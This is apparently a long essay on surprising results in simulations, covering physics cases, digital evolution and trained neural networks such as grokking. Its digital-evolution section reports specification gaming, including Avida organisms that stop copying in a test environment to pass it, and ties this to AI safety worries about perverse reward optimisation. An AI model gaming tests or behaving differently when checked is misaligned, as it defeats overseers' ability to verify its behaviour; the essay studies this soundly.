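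Later work confirmed the transition and made the numbers more precise. *Do Hard Spheres have Natural Boundaries?* reports that when fluid and solid coexist, the spheres fill 0.494 of the space in the fluid and 0.545 in the solid, which correspond to volumes about 1.50 and 1.36 times that of the tightest packing. All the jumps that Alder and Wainwright listed occurred at volumes larger than both, where the fluid is the stable phase, so they had been watching crystals that were slow to melt. The entropy argument explains why freezing is possible, but physicists still wanted a full theory of the transition decades later. *The elusive fluid-and-crystal coexistence state in simulations of monodisperse, hard-sphere colloids* (2024) treats the two pure phases as well established, but finds that simulations had yet to show a uniform system spontaneously separating into fluid and crystal.

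No real molecule is a hard sphere, but some artificial particles come close. According to *Hard Spheres* (2009), Peter Pusey and William van Megen observed the same freezing in 1986, almost thirty years after the simulations, in a suspension of tiny particles that strongly repel one another at short range.

### Lorenz restarts a weather model

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across his result in 1961 while testing whether statistical formulas could forecast weather as well as the equations of motion could. He needed an artificial atmosphere whose weather never repeated itself, and he had found one with twelve variables that ran on a small office computer.

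Lorenz told the story more than thirty years later in *The Essence of Chaos* (1993). Wanting to examine part of a run more closely, he typed in a line of numbers from the printout, restarted the machine and went for coffee. When he came back an hour later, the machine had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones. He first suspected a weak vacuum tube, a common fault. Before calling for repairs, he compared the two printouts to find where the mistake had occurred.

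Lorenz's two runs agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last printed digit, then by several, and the difference kept doubling about every four simulated days. A faulty tube would have produced a sudden break instead. Lorenz realised that the machine stored numbers to six digits but printed only three, so the values he had typed in were rounded.

Lorenz recalled that all resemblance between the runs disappeared in the second month, and the arithmetic fits his account. Rounding to three decimal places creates an error of at most 0.0005. Doubling every four days, that error grows by a factor of 2,048 in 44 days, which makes it about as large as the numbers themselves.

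He was right to expect the machine to repeat itself, since a working computer gives the same output from the same input. His only mistake was thinking that he had given it the same input, when he had taken a shortcut in typing it. In that respect his surprise was like Turing's over the forgotten voltages, but the typing shortcut is only part of the story.

But Lorenz had also assumed, as many scientists did, that such a small difference would not matter, because small errors stayed small in the systems they had experience with. Rounding in the printout revealed the growth of the error, but the twelve equations caused it, so the result was not an artefact. Within two years Lorenz had found the same behaviour in a model with only three variables. In his 1963 paper, *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, he argued that a system which stays within bounds and never repeats itself will ordinarily be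 sensitive to small changes.

Henri Poincaré had already written in 1908 that tiny differences in a starting state could produce enormous ones later, and had used the weather as an example. Lorenz added a worked case in which the differences grew at a measurable rate.

Twelve equations could not show whether the real atmosphere behaves like this. If it does, nobody can forecast the exact weather many weeks ahead, because nobody can measure the present weather perfectly. Models that resembled the atmosphere more closely suggested that it does. In 1966 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared several of them and estimated that small errors double in about five days.

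### A wire made of gold

Uzi Landman and his colleagues saw something in a simulation that experimenters later found in the laboratory. In 1990 they published a molecular dynamics study of a nickel tip approaching a sheet of gold. When the tip came close, gold atoms jumped across to it. When the researchers pulled the tip away, the gold stretched into a wire about a nanometre thick instead of snapping off.

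*Surprised by a Nanowire* (Lenhard, 2005) quotes Landman as saying that this amazed the team, because "gold is not supposed to do this." Landman's expectation was reasonable and came from how gold behaves in pieces large enough to handle. But he does not seem to have written it down before the run, and the quotation comes from a later interview.

The team had built the model from well-known laws of how atoms interact. Nobody could solve the exact quantum equations for so many atoms, so simulations of this kind use approximate forces whose strengths the modellers adjust. Experiments on real gold later ruled out the possibility that the wire was only a product of those approximations. *Materials by numbers* (Landman, 2005) lists experiments with scanning tunnelling microscopes, force microscopes and other devices that confirmed the predicted properties of such wires. Electron microscopes have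 since produced images of gold wires a single atom thick.

Lenhard, a philosopher of science, considers what the team understood. He cites a standard, which Richard Feynman took from Paul Dirac, that a person understands an equation if she can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it. By this standard nobody understood the gold wire, since nobody could have foreseen it from the laws of quantum mechanics. Lenhard says that a "complexity barrier" stands between the laws and the behaviour. Simulation offers control instead of this kind of understanding. By changing the conditions and watching the results, researchers get a feeling for how the model behaves and learn how to produce the effects they want, even though the model remains epistemically opaque.

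Another of Landman's simulations illustrates this better than the wire does. He simulated a lubricant with long molecules in a gap a few nanometres wide between two sliding surfaces. The molecules arranged themselves in layers, like a soft solid, and friction rose. When the researchers made the width of the gap oscillate slightly, the layers broke up and friction fell. They learned how to reduce the friction without deriving anything from quantum theory.

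Lenhard describes how the team worked but understates what they came to understand about the wire. Landman explains its strength through dislocations, which are faults in the regular stacking of a crystal's atoms. Ordinary metal bends easily because dislocations move through it. In a wire with a radius of one nanometre, the pressure needed to create a dislocation is more than ten times the pressure at which a large piece of gold gives way, so the wire has to stretch in another way. Stress builds up until the atoms in the neck suddenly rearrange, then builds up again, and the pulling force rises and falls about once per layer of atoms. Landman puts the strength of such a wire at 3 to 4 gigapascals, over ten times that of ordinary gold.

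This is an explanation of the usual kind, and someone who understands it could predict that other very thin metal wires will be unusually strong. But it concerns crystals and does not start from the quantum laws, so Lenhard is right that how those laws lead to the wire remains unclear. He could also reply that the team needed the simulation to learn that there was something to explain.

Landman's team held two conflicting beliefs, one about the forces between atoms and one about how gold behaves. Nobody had noticed the conflict because finding it required a very long calculation. The simulation exposed it, and experiments showed which belief was wrong. The case is consistent with Beisbart and Norton's view of simulation as inference, and with Parke's view of when a simulation can reveal a hidden mechanism at the level of atoms.

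### The dispute over supercooled water

Experiments confirmed the simulation's prediction about the gold wire. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) describes another case, in which two groups ran the same model of water, got different answers and argued about it for seven years.

Very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C, but at around −40 °C it freezes almost at once. In 1976 Austen Angell and Robin Speedy found that below −20 °C water becomes much easier to compress, as though it were about to change into something else. In the early 1990s Gene Stanley proposed that very cold water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. Experimenters could not easily check this because the water froze before they could measure it.

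A simulation can test whether a model of water has two liquid forms by calculating its free energy at each density. The low points, called basins, mark the states in which the substance can settle, so two liquids would give two basins. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two basins in a model called ST2. In 2011 David Chandler of Berkeley announced that he and his student David Limmer had found only one. Debenedetti was astonished. Simulators often disagree because they use different models, but both groups used ST2. A fully specified model has only one correct answer at a given temperature and pressure, so at least one group had to be wrong about ST2, regardless of how real water behaves.

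The Berkeley group thought that the Princeton runs were too short and that the supposed second liquid was ice that had not finished forming. This was a reasonable suspicion, since stopping Alder and Wainwright's simulation of spheres too early would have missed the jump. The Princeton group made their program three or four times faster, ran it for longer and still saw no ice. They repeated the calculation with half a dozen methods and found two basins each time. By 2013 they suspected a bug in the Berkeley code, but they could not look for it without the code itself. They obtained it only in 2016, after Chandler had written in *Nature* that the scripts were available on request.

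Jeremy Palmer, who had joined the Princeton group to work on its programs, took a week or two to pick out three or four places where an error might be, and a few months to test them. The cause was a shortcut the Berkeley group had used for speed. Their program produced new arrangements of the molecules by running short bursts of molecular dynamics, and each burst had to start with suitable velocities. The usual method draws these at random from the range that fits the chosen temperature. The Berkeley code instead swapped the velocities of atoms between pairs of molecules. As a result, the molecules behaved as if they were tens of degrees hotter than the setting, and at that temperature the model has only one liquid form. When the Princeton group replaced the swap with a standard method, the second basin appeared.

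Limmer still defended the method in 2018, arguing that a simulation can in principle start with velocities chosen in many ways. That is generally true, but it does not explain why the molecules were too hot. Other groups have confirmed the Princeton calculations.

The false result, that very cold water resembles normal water, had looked quite ordinary, and Physics Today calls it seemingly unremarkable. The problem came to light because another group had run the same model. Builders who look for artefacts only when an output startles them will miss errors of this kind. For most of the seven years, the obstacle was that one group could not read the other's code. Palmer found the fault within months of receiving it, so the long delay was not due to the length or difficulty of the computation.

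The outcome settled what ST2 implies, but not whether real water has two liquid forms. When Physics Today asked Debenedetti whether the resolution had brought anyone closer to knowing that, he answered "No." ST2 gets some properties of water right and many others wrong, and he thought confirmation would have to come from experiments. A later experimental paper, published in *Science* in 2020 and cited in *Ising Model for the Freezing Transition* (2023), claims in its title to have observed the transition in bulk supercooled water under pressure.

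### How often does this happen?

A single sound case is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. The string simulation refuted the claim that a weak disturbance always spreads energy quickly among the modes. The gold wire simulation made it hard to deny that a simulation can lead physicists to a property of a real material before they have seen it.

Such cases cannot show how often a startling output is a discovery, because physicists rarely publish the ones that turn out to be errors. If 95 of every hundred startling outputs came from bugs that the builders fixed within a week, the builders would write papers about the other five at most, and someone who learned about simulation from journals would conclude that startling outputs are nearly always genuine. The water dispute became public only because two well-known groups were using the same model. Nobody has counted the runs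 that turned out as their builders expected, so nobody can say how common surprises of any kind are.

The evidence about what people expected is also uneven. Lorenz and Alder were looking back over more than thirty years, so hindsight bias may have coloured their memories. Fermi's group wrote within about two years of their first runs, but after they had seen the results. Only the hard-sphere vote preceded the published result. Half of the voters, and the man who ran the simulation, had expected the spheres to freeze, so a result's reputation for being surprising can be misleading.

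## Surprises reported from artificial evolution and agent models

A physicist who simulates a string or a box of spheres writes down how it behaves. In artificial evolution, researchers write the rules for producing candidate solutions and choosing among them, but not the solutions themselves.

Suppose an engineer wants a program that makes a simulated robot walk. She starts with a few hundred random programs and has the computer repeat three steps:

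1. It runs each program and scores it, for example by how far the robot gets before it falls.
2. It discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers.
3. It makes small random changes to the copies, which become the next generation.

Researchers call the scoring rule a fitness function. In some systems without one, programs copy themselves and compete for memory or processor time, so the fastest copiers become more common, much as in nature. Both kinds of system can be fully specified despite their random changes, just as a Monte Carlo simulation can.

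*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand reports of digital evolution systems surprising the people who built them. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted the stories into four groups: scores that did not measure what the researcher wanted, bugs that evolving programs exploited, legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researcher expected, and results that resembled those in biology.

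### Playing dead in Avida

In Avida, short programs called digital organisms copy themselves and compete for processor time. Copying errors introduce variation. An organism that performs certain logical tasks on the numbers it receives can run faster and so copy itself faster.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how such organisms come to withstand frequent mutations. Ever-faster copying would have made the results harder to interpret, so he tried to prevent it. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Ofria expected this to stop copying rates from rising. They stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

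The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These organisms passed the test because they did not copy during it, and back in the main population they copied faster than their parents.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could benefit from the task afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, as it ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

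Ofria was right that rates cannot rise if the system removes every faster mutant, but he wrongly assumed that a mutant's speed in the test was its speed everywhere. He could explain the result from his own set-up, so this was a mere surprise. The same thing could happen in any system with inherited variation, a test that removes some individuals, and a detectable difference between the test and ordinary conditions. Lehman and colleagues note that "you get what you select for", a rule with the same moral, is used by biologists who breed proteins for practical uses.

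### Scores, bugs and real solutions

Ofria's filter was a badly written criterion, and Peter Krcah wrote a simpler one when he tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. So he scored them instead by how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some of the best scores then came from creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which fell head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

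Krcah mainly learned that his scoring rules did not reward what he wanted them to reward. Lehman and colleagues think such mismatches are probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. They connect them with the concern in AI safety research that a system optimised for a sensible-looking reward may do something perverse. They also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about such outcomes, though even they are sometimes surprised. This suggests that some of the surprise comes from lack of practice.

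In 1997 Robert Feldt used artificial evolution to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the evolutionary program produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the program, so he suspected the physics simulator.

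Feldt was right. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero, as a three-digit mileage counter goes from 999 to 000. Some evolved programs applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero, and therefore calculated no strain on the plane or the pilot. The result was an artefact with no bearing on real aircraft, but it taught Feldt something about software, and he later proposed using evolution to search other programs for faults.

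In the third detailed case, Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon had built a model called Aevol to study gene order, but their results on gene order did not hold up. When Knibbe met the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor, she told him that the only clear signal was a link between mutation rate and genome size. The link appeared in both coding and non-coding DNA. She thought it was trivial, but Duret told her that the non-coding part was a scoop.

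Biologists already knew from real microbes that higher mutation rates go with smaller genomes, a pattern called Drake's rule. Existing theory predicted this only for the coding part of the genome, because having more genes creates more places where a mutation can do harm. But the Aevol simulation also included mutations that duplicate or delete long stretches of DNA. A longer genome undergoes more of these, even if the extra DNA is noncoding, and a deletion that starts in noncoding DNA can remove genes too. When these mutations are frequent, lineages with shorter genomes leave more intact offspring. The finding led to a more general mathematical model of how genomes evolve.

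This case comes closest to Currie's productive surprise. The result went beyond a theory that biologists applied to living things, and the builders had not designed the model to reproduce Drake's rule, so its agreement with real microbes is some independent support. But Knibbe was not surprised, and someone who knew which theories the result bore on had to tell her that it mattered. Researchers who follow up only the results that surprise them will miss ones like this.

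Richard Lenski and colleagues also used Avida to test whether the most complex logical task in the environment would evolve. The task is to compare two 32-bit numbers and report whether they are equal. It evolved in about half of the populations. In several of those, some mutations along the way were harmful, and in two cases a single mutation halved fitness. This contradicts the general claim that complex features can evolve only through harmless or beneficial steps. The experiment does not show how often real organisms evolve complex features through harmful steps, which biologists would have to study directly.

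Lehman and colleagues would put the general point more strongly, since they cite an argument that digital populations are instances of evolution and not merely simulations of it. If so, a claim about what evolution can do is partly a claim about Avida itself, much as a mathematician studying Conway's grid is studying the grid itself. This seems right, but it covers only claims about what is possible and does not make Avida a good guide to bacteria.

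Whether a result is a loophole or a real solution depends partly on what the researcher wanted. Antoine Cully and colleagues had a computer search for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution because Cully's team wanted as many gaits as possible. The same gait would have been a loophole if the team had wanted the robot to carry a tray.

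Some of the stories do not concern fully specified models. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart. It worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it performed worse when he switched off components that were not connected to the main circuit. Nobody had written down the chip's electromagnetic quirks, so this surprise was closer to McClintock's than to Epstein's. Another team's program scored nearly a million points in the Atari game Q\*bert by exploiting a bug that the game's original developers had not known about. The code contained all the rules, but the researchers had not written it.

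### The runs that nobody reported

Lehman and colleagues say their examples suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. The collection cannot support this, because they asked for surprising stories and picked what they call the "greatest hits". As with the physics cases, nobody counted the runs that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey, which could better measure how often researchers are surprised.

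Journals probably err in the opposite direction and show fewer surprises than occurred, because researchers usually fix the bug or rewrite the score and then report only the final experiment. Correcting for that was a good reason to collect the anecdotes, but the collection doesn't supply the missing total.

Lehman and colleagues also warn that hindsight bias can make these results look obvious, and add that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. Their reports are reasonable evidence that they felt surprised, but not that they had good reason to be.

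### A test for emergence

People who study artificial life often call results like these emergent. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, observed that the field had plenty of reported cases but no agreed definition. They offered a test instead, a sort of certification mark. It involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three conditions:

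1. Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language, L1.
2. Observation: the observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the running system in another language, L2.
3. Surprise: the observer cannot readily see how the interactions in L1 produce the behaviour in L2, and so the behaviour surprises her.

In the Avida case, L1 would describe instructions, copying errors and the rule for deleting mutants, while L2 would include phrases like "playing dead". Ofria designed the procedure and was still confused by the result, so the case seems to pass the test. Feldt's braking programs are a more doubtful case. He did not know about the overflow, so on a strict reading he did not fully know the design.

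One objection is that the third condition makes emergence depend on the observer. The run would be emergent for Ofria when he noticed the rising rates but not after he found the cause, and it would never be emergent for someone who had heard the story beforehand. Parke's complaint about Morgan's distinction applies here too, but Bedau's weak emergence avoids the problem.

Ronald and Sipper (2001) partly anticipate this. They admit that people are easily surprised, "as any novice magician will attest", and instead emphasize how quickly the surprise fades, meaning how hard the observer has to work to connect the two descriptions. This is an improvement, because the difficulty of an explanation is more stable than a feeling. But the difficulty still varies with what the observer knows, so the test is best understood as a record of how a system looks to a certain group of people at a certain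 time.

### Cooperation on a grid

In few of the collection's cases did someone outside the project try to make the surprising result disappear. A 1990s dispute about agent models, in which many simple players follow rules, shows how this can be done.

When any two members of a population are equally likely to meet in a prisoner's dilemma, defectors take over because they always score higher. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May asked what happens when players meet only their neighbours. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter in a 2024 textbook by Luis Izquierdo, Segismundo Izquierdo and William Sandholm, sets out their rules. Each cell of a grid holds one player, who either cooperates or defects. Everyone plays once with each of their eight neighbours and once with themselves. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A defector gets 1.85 against a cooperator, who gets nothing, and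 two defectors get nothing. All players then update at once, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

Cooperation survived even though the players had no memory and could not punish anyone. Clusters of cooperators grew, collided and broke up, and for most starting patterns the share of cooperators stayed close to 0.318.

Neither side wins, partly because cooperators gain along straight borders and lose at corners. A defector on a straight border touches three cooperators and scores 3 × 1.85 = 5.55. The cooperators facing it score 6, so it switches to cooperation. But a defector at the corner of a square block touches five cooperators and scores 9.25. No cooperator can score more than 9, so the cooperators around that corner switch to defection. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, gives the same explanation for a version in which players do not play themselves.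 It does not show why the share should be 0.318.

In 1993 Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected to Nowak and May's assumption that all players update at the same moment, since animals and people seldom act in unison. They reran the model on a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the centre. When everyone updated together, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. But when they let at most one player update at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. They got the same result whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

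Timing makes such a difference because a player that switches alone raises the scores of the defectors beside it. When everyone updates together, a whole row of defectors along a straight edge switches at once, and the edge moves back. If only one of them switches, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators each and score 4 × 1.85 = 7.4. The best-scoring cooperator within reach of the player that switched has 7, so that player goes back to defecting at its next turn. Straight edges therefore stop retreating, while corners continue to advance.

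Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994 in the journal that had published the objection. They argued that cooperators and defectors can also coexist when players interact in continuous time. *More Spatial Games*, from the same year, also examines this question, along with rules that involve chance and irregular grids.

Both sides were partly right, because the outcome depends on how much a defector gains. *Robustness and fragility*, the next chapter of the Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm textbook, tests the 1992 result by changing one assumption at a time. With the original payoff of 1.85, updating the players one after another ends cooperation, as Huberman and Glance had found. Cooperation also fails to take hold if players don't play themselves, or if two defectors get 0.1 points each instead of nothing. The share of cooperators falls from about 32 per cent to about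 15 per cent if players choose at random 4 per cent of the time, and to about 3 per cent if they do so 5 per cent of the time.

The chapter then lowers the defector's payoff to 1.3 and makes all four changes together, with random choices at 5 per cent. From a starting grid with 25 per cent cooperators, more than half the players cooperate in the long run. When a single defector on a straight edge switches to cooperating, its defecting neighbours score 4 × 1.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.6 and the best cooperator within reach scores 6, so the player goes on cooperating, unlike in the earlier calculation.

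The steady share of 0.318 in Nowak and May's original run, which had raised the possibility of a universal constant, was therefore an artefact of arbitrary choices about timing and self-play. Their more general finding, that players who meet only their neighbours can sustain cooperation without memory, survived the same changes when the temptation to defect was smaller. Huberman and Glance were right about the run they repeated but went too far in doubting the general finding.

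Changing an arbitrary choice in a model shows whether the result depends on it, but not which choice is correct, because that depends on what is being modelled. Huberman and Glance allow that seasons can synchronise reproduction, so simultaneous updating may suit some species. They also found that when players respond to out-of-date scores, longer delays lead to more cooperation. But simultaneous updating does not always favour cooperation. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations* describes the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which cooperating is the best reply to a defector. When players in that game cooperate with some probability, living on a grid promotes cooperation only if they update at different times. A modeller cannot tell in advance how the timing will affect her result, so she has to run the model both ways.

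## Unexpected abilities in trained networks and their explanations afterwards

Robert Feldt wrote the rules for producing braking programs, but he did not write the winning programs. Similarly, people who train neural networks write the rule by which a network changes and collect the examples it learns from, but they do not write the finished network.

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve to the next layer. Training starts with random weights. The computer runs the network on an example, uses a loss function to measure how far the output is from the right answer, and works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the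 loss, and repeats this with other examples. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give a formula for this step, which for a single weight w amounts to

new w = old w − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Afterwards researchers test the network on examples they held back.

A network with one weight, w, might output w times its input. If its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, the loss is (6 − 2w)². If w starts at 1 and the step size ε is 0.05, the first step raises w to 1.8, the second raises it to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3. The programmer never wrote down the 3, which came from the example. Large language models have billions of weights, and most of their examples are passages of text in which the right answer is the next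 word.

### What the builders have written down

Whether a trained network counts as a fully specified model depends on whether "model" means the training procedure, the finished weights or the system people use.

The training procedure consists of code, settings, starting weights and data. Stein and Raidl point out that a researcher who has the learning algorithm, the source code, the settings and the data has a complete representation of the learning process. Apart from small differences in how machines round, nothing else affects the result. But the data come from the world, and when Stein and Raidl compare network training to a complex natural system, the training data correspond to the environment. In 2020 OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who read 250 tokens a minute without a break would need more than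 2,000 years to finish. Morgan's argument begins with a builder who knows what went into her model, but nobody who builds a large language model knows this about it.

A trained network's weights are a list of numbers. Together with the input and any random numbers used in choosing words, they determine the output, just as each pattern on Conway's grid determines the next. The network is fully specified in that sense, but nobody chose its weights. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) observes that the learning system takes over modelling work that people typically did themselves. A climate modeller decides to include ocean currents and can say which terms in her equations represent them. The builders of a network are more like programmers who have inherited an enormous routine that they have never read and that no earlier programmer understood.

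After its builders have finished, a deployed system also receives questions from users, and often web pages and the output of other programs. It is therefore not fully specified. The same was true of Simon's time-sharing computers, whose engineers had designed everything except the users. In 2026 developers disclosed that AI agents in use had behaved in ways the developers had not anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

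### Whether a trained network can confound its builders

On one reading, trained networks can confound people as experiments do. Beisbart calls a study over-controlled when its own assumptions already imply the result, and training seems to escape this charge. A programmer can train a language model without knowing what most of the text says, much as Beisbart's experimenter can watch a fluid without knowing the equations that govern it. The contents of the data file help to imply the result, but they are not among the programmer's assumptions.

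Beisbart and Norton's distinction between discovery and inference suggests a limit to the comparison. Training adds no new observations. It transforms text in which people recorded what they had observed, so it is more like analysing Millikan's readings than watching his oil drops. Even so, a network can expose a pattern in the text that no one had noticed, and people may learn from it about the writers or the things they described.

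On the other reading, every output still traces back to the weights and the data, so the network can do no more than surprise. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint from Radboud University, takes a strong version of this position. It calls the claim that nobody knows how these systems work "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". It argues that people know the structure because they designed and built it, and that they also know what the network is for and which mathematical function it is meant to approximate.

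*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites a finding by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues about networks trained to do one simple kind of addition. The networks learned one of two methods, which the researchers named Clock and Pizza. Nobody deliberately built in either method. Someone who knew only that a network was designed to add would have to examine its weights to find out which one it used.

Philosophers disagree about why such answers are hard to find. Humphreys argued that simulations involve too many steps for a person to follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) prefers a broader notion of opacity, which covers any simulation whose modellers are uncertain why it works, whatever the reason. It holds that deep networks, which have many layers, share the problem. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, concludes that Humphreys's kind of opacity is only part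 of the problem, and that researchers also lack informative descriptions of networks at a higher level than the individual weights.

Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing which patterns in the world the learned function encodes. Learning opacity is not understanding how the weights changed during training. This second kind is close to the difficulty of following a simulation, since each weight's next step depends on the current values of the others. Stein and Raidl describe a network that learned a task when researchers drew its starting weights from one random distribution, but failed when they changed one parameter of that distribution. In another comparison, a change of this sort altered the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points.

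Although the researchers in these cases had access to everything, they lacked what Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding, the ability to control a result and to foresee its general character without calculating it. Stein and Raidl say choosing starting weights is often a matter of guesswork.

The two readings can be compared by asking what ultimately explains the surprise. If the code and settings explain it, the builders overlooked a consequence of their own choices, as Ofria did when his digital organisms evaded his test. If the explanation is a pattern in the data that nobody knew about, the result is closer to an experimental finding, because the builders could not have discovered it by rereading what they wrote.

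### Learning from the prompt

In the best-known early case, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text that a user supplies. For instance, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, it could supply the French for the fourth. Its weights did not change, because training was already over. Nobody had written a routine for learning from examples, and the training rule had rewarded only predicting the next token.

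It is less clear how much this surprised the builders. GPT-2 had already shown a weaker form of the ability, and Brown and colleagues were testing whether it would improve in a larger model. They had hoped for an improvement, though its size may have startled them.

A natural explanation is that the ability comes partly from how people wrote the training data, which the builders did not specify. Glossaries, lists and worked exercises repeat a pattern many times, and a network that picks up the pattern will predict the rest of the page better. This explains why the ability would be useful in training, but not how the weights produce it.

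### Grokking

A much smaller case allows a fuller explanation, because its builders knew every item of data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. Much of this was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They gave a network some of the entries in a table and tested it on the others.

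In their most dramatic example, a network learned division on a clock with 97 hours by training on half the entries in the division table. It got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps, but showed little sign of solving the rest until about 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to get almost all of the rest right. The researchers called this delayed success grokking, slang for understanding something thoroughly. They also found that networks given fewer examples needed more training to succeed.

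Engineers had good reason not to expect the delay. A network that gives the right answers for its training examples but does no better than chance on others has usually memorised the examples, a failure called overfitting. Engineers commonly stop training at or before that point because they expect results on new examples to get worse. They would have found nothing in the code for an arithmetic table to suggest waiting a thousand times longer.

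About a year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reconstruct a trained network's method from its weights and internal activity. Their network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), it had a single layer, and its task was to add on a clock with 113 hours, for which there are only 113², or 12,769, possible sums.

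The network had learned to add by rotation. On an ordinary clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and another 60, so the hand points to 2. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the corresponding calculation for two numbers a and b on a clock with p hours:

1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle, ωa for a and ωb for b. Here ω is 2πk/p, and the whole number k sets how many times the hand goes round as a number counts up from 0 to p.
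2. It combines them by the rules of school trigonometry, such as cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.
3. For each possible answer c it calculates cos ω(a + b − c), which reaches its highest value, 1, when c is the correct sum.

With only one value of k, the right answer would barely outscore the closest wrong ones. With 113 hours and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by one hour scores 0.9985. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k. If it used 1 and 14, for example, the right answer would score 2 and the best wrong answer, eight hours away, would score about 1.90. The margin would grow from 0.0015 to about 0.1.

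Nanda and colleagues could then look for the cosines and sines while the network was still failing its tests. They found three phases of training. The network first memorised the examples. It then built up the trigonometric method, while the memorised answers still dominated its output. Finally it lost the memorised answers, and its score on new sums rose suddenly even though the method had developed gradually.

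Several later results support this explanation. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a network so simple that a set of successful weights can be derived on paper, with waves that reinforce one another only at the right answer. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already shown that researchers could control the delay, which they traced to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training examples almost at once, but it does well on new ones only when its weights are within a narrower range, which they may take a long time to reach. Using this idea, they produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Being able to produce and eliminate an effect is a good test of an explanation, and is roughly what Lenhard means by pragmatic understanding.

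The causes of the delay are less settled than the method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* describes a competition between memorising and generalising. Memorising takes more weight for each extra example, while the trigonometric method needs the same amount however many sums it covers, so a training rule that penalises large weights eventually favours the trigonometric method. *Grokking modular arithmetic* suggests instead that, once the loss has fallen far enough, the network can reduce it further only by learning the right features. In 2024, *Clustering and Alignment* still described it as an open problem to explain the course of training as thoroughly as the finished method.

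Grokking largely bears out Morgan's prediction about models. The builders had specified every sum and every rule, and other researchers explained the network's finished method by examining the network itself, without needing any new fact about the world. But the result also meets Currie's conditions for productive surprise, because it upset a belief about training in general. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in other methods of fitting data, including linear regression, so the revision had to cover more than neural networks.

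The case also supports Beisbart's diagnosis. Nanda and colleagues made the network's calculation easy to understand by describing it at a higher level, as rotation, without shortening the calculation itself.

### How a language model prepares a rhyme

Anthropic made a similar attempt with its own language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is far too large to describe completely. Its researchers asked how the model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude writes one word at a time, and they guessed that it did so without much forethought until the end of the second line, where it would pick a word that rhymed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" but found that it did.

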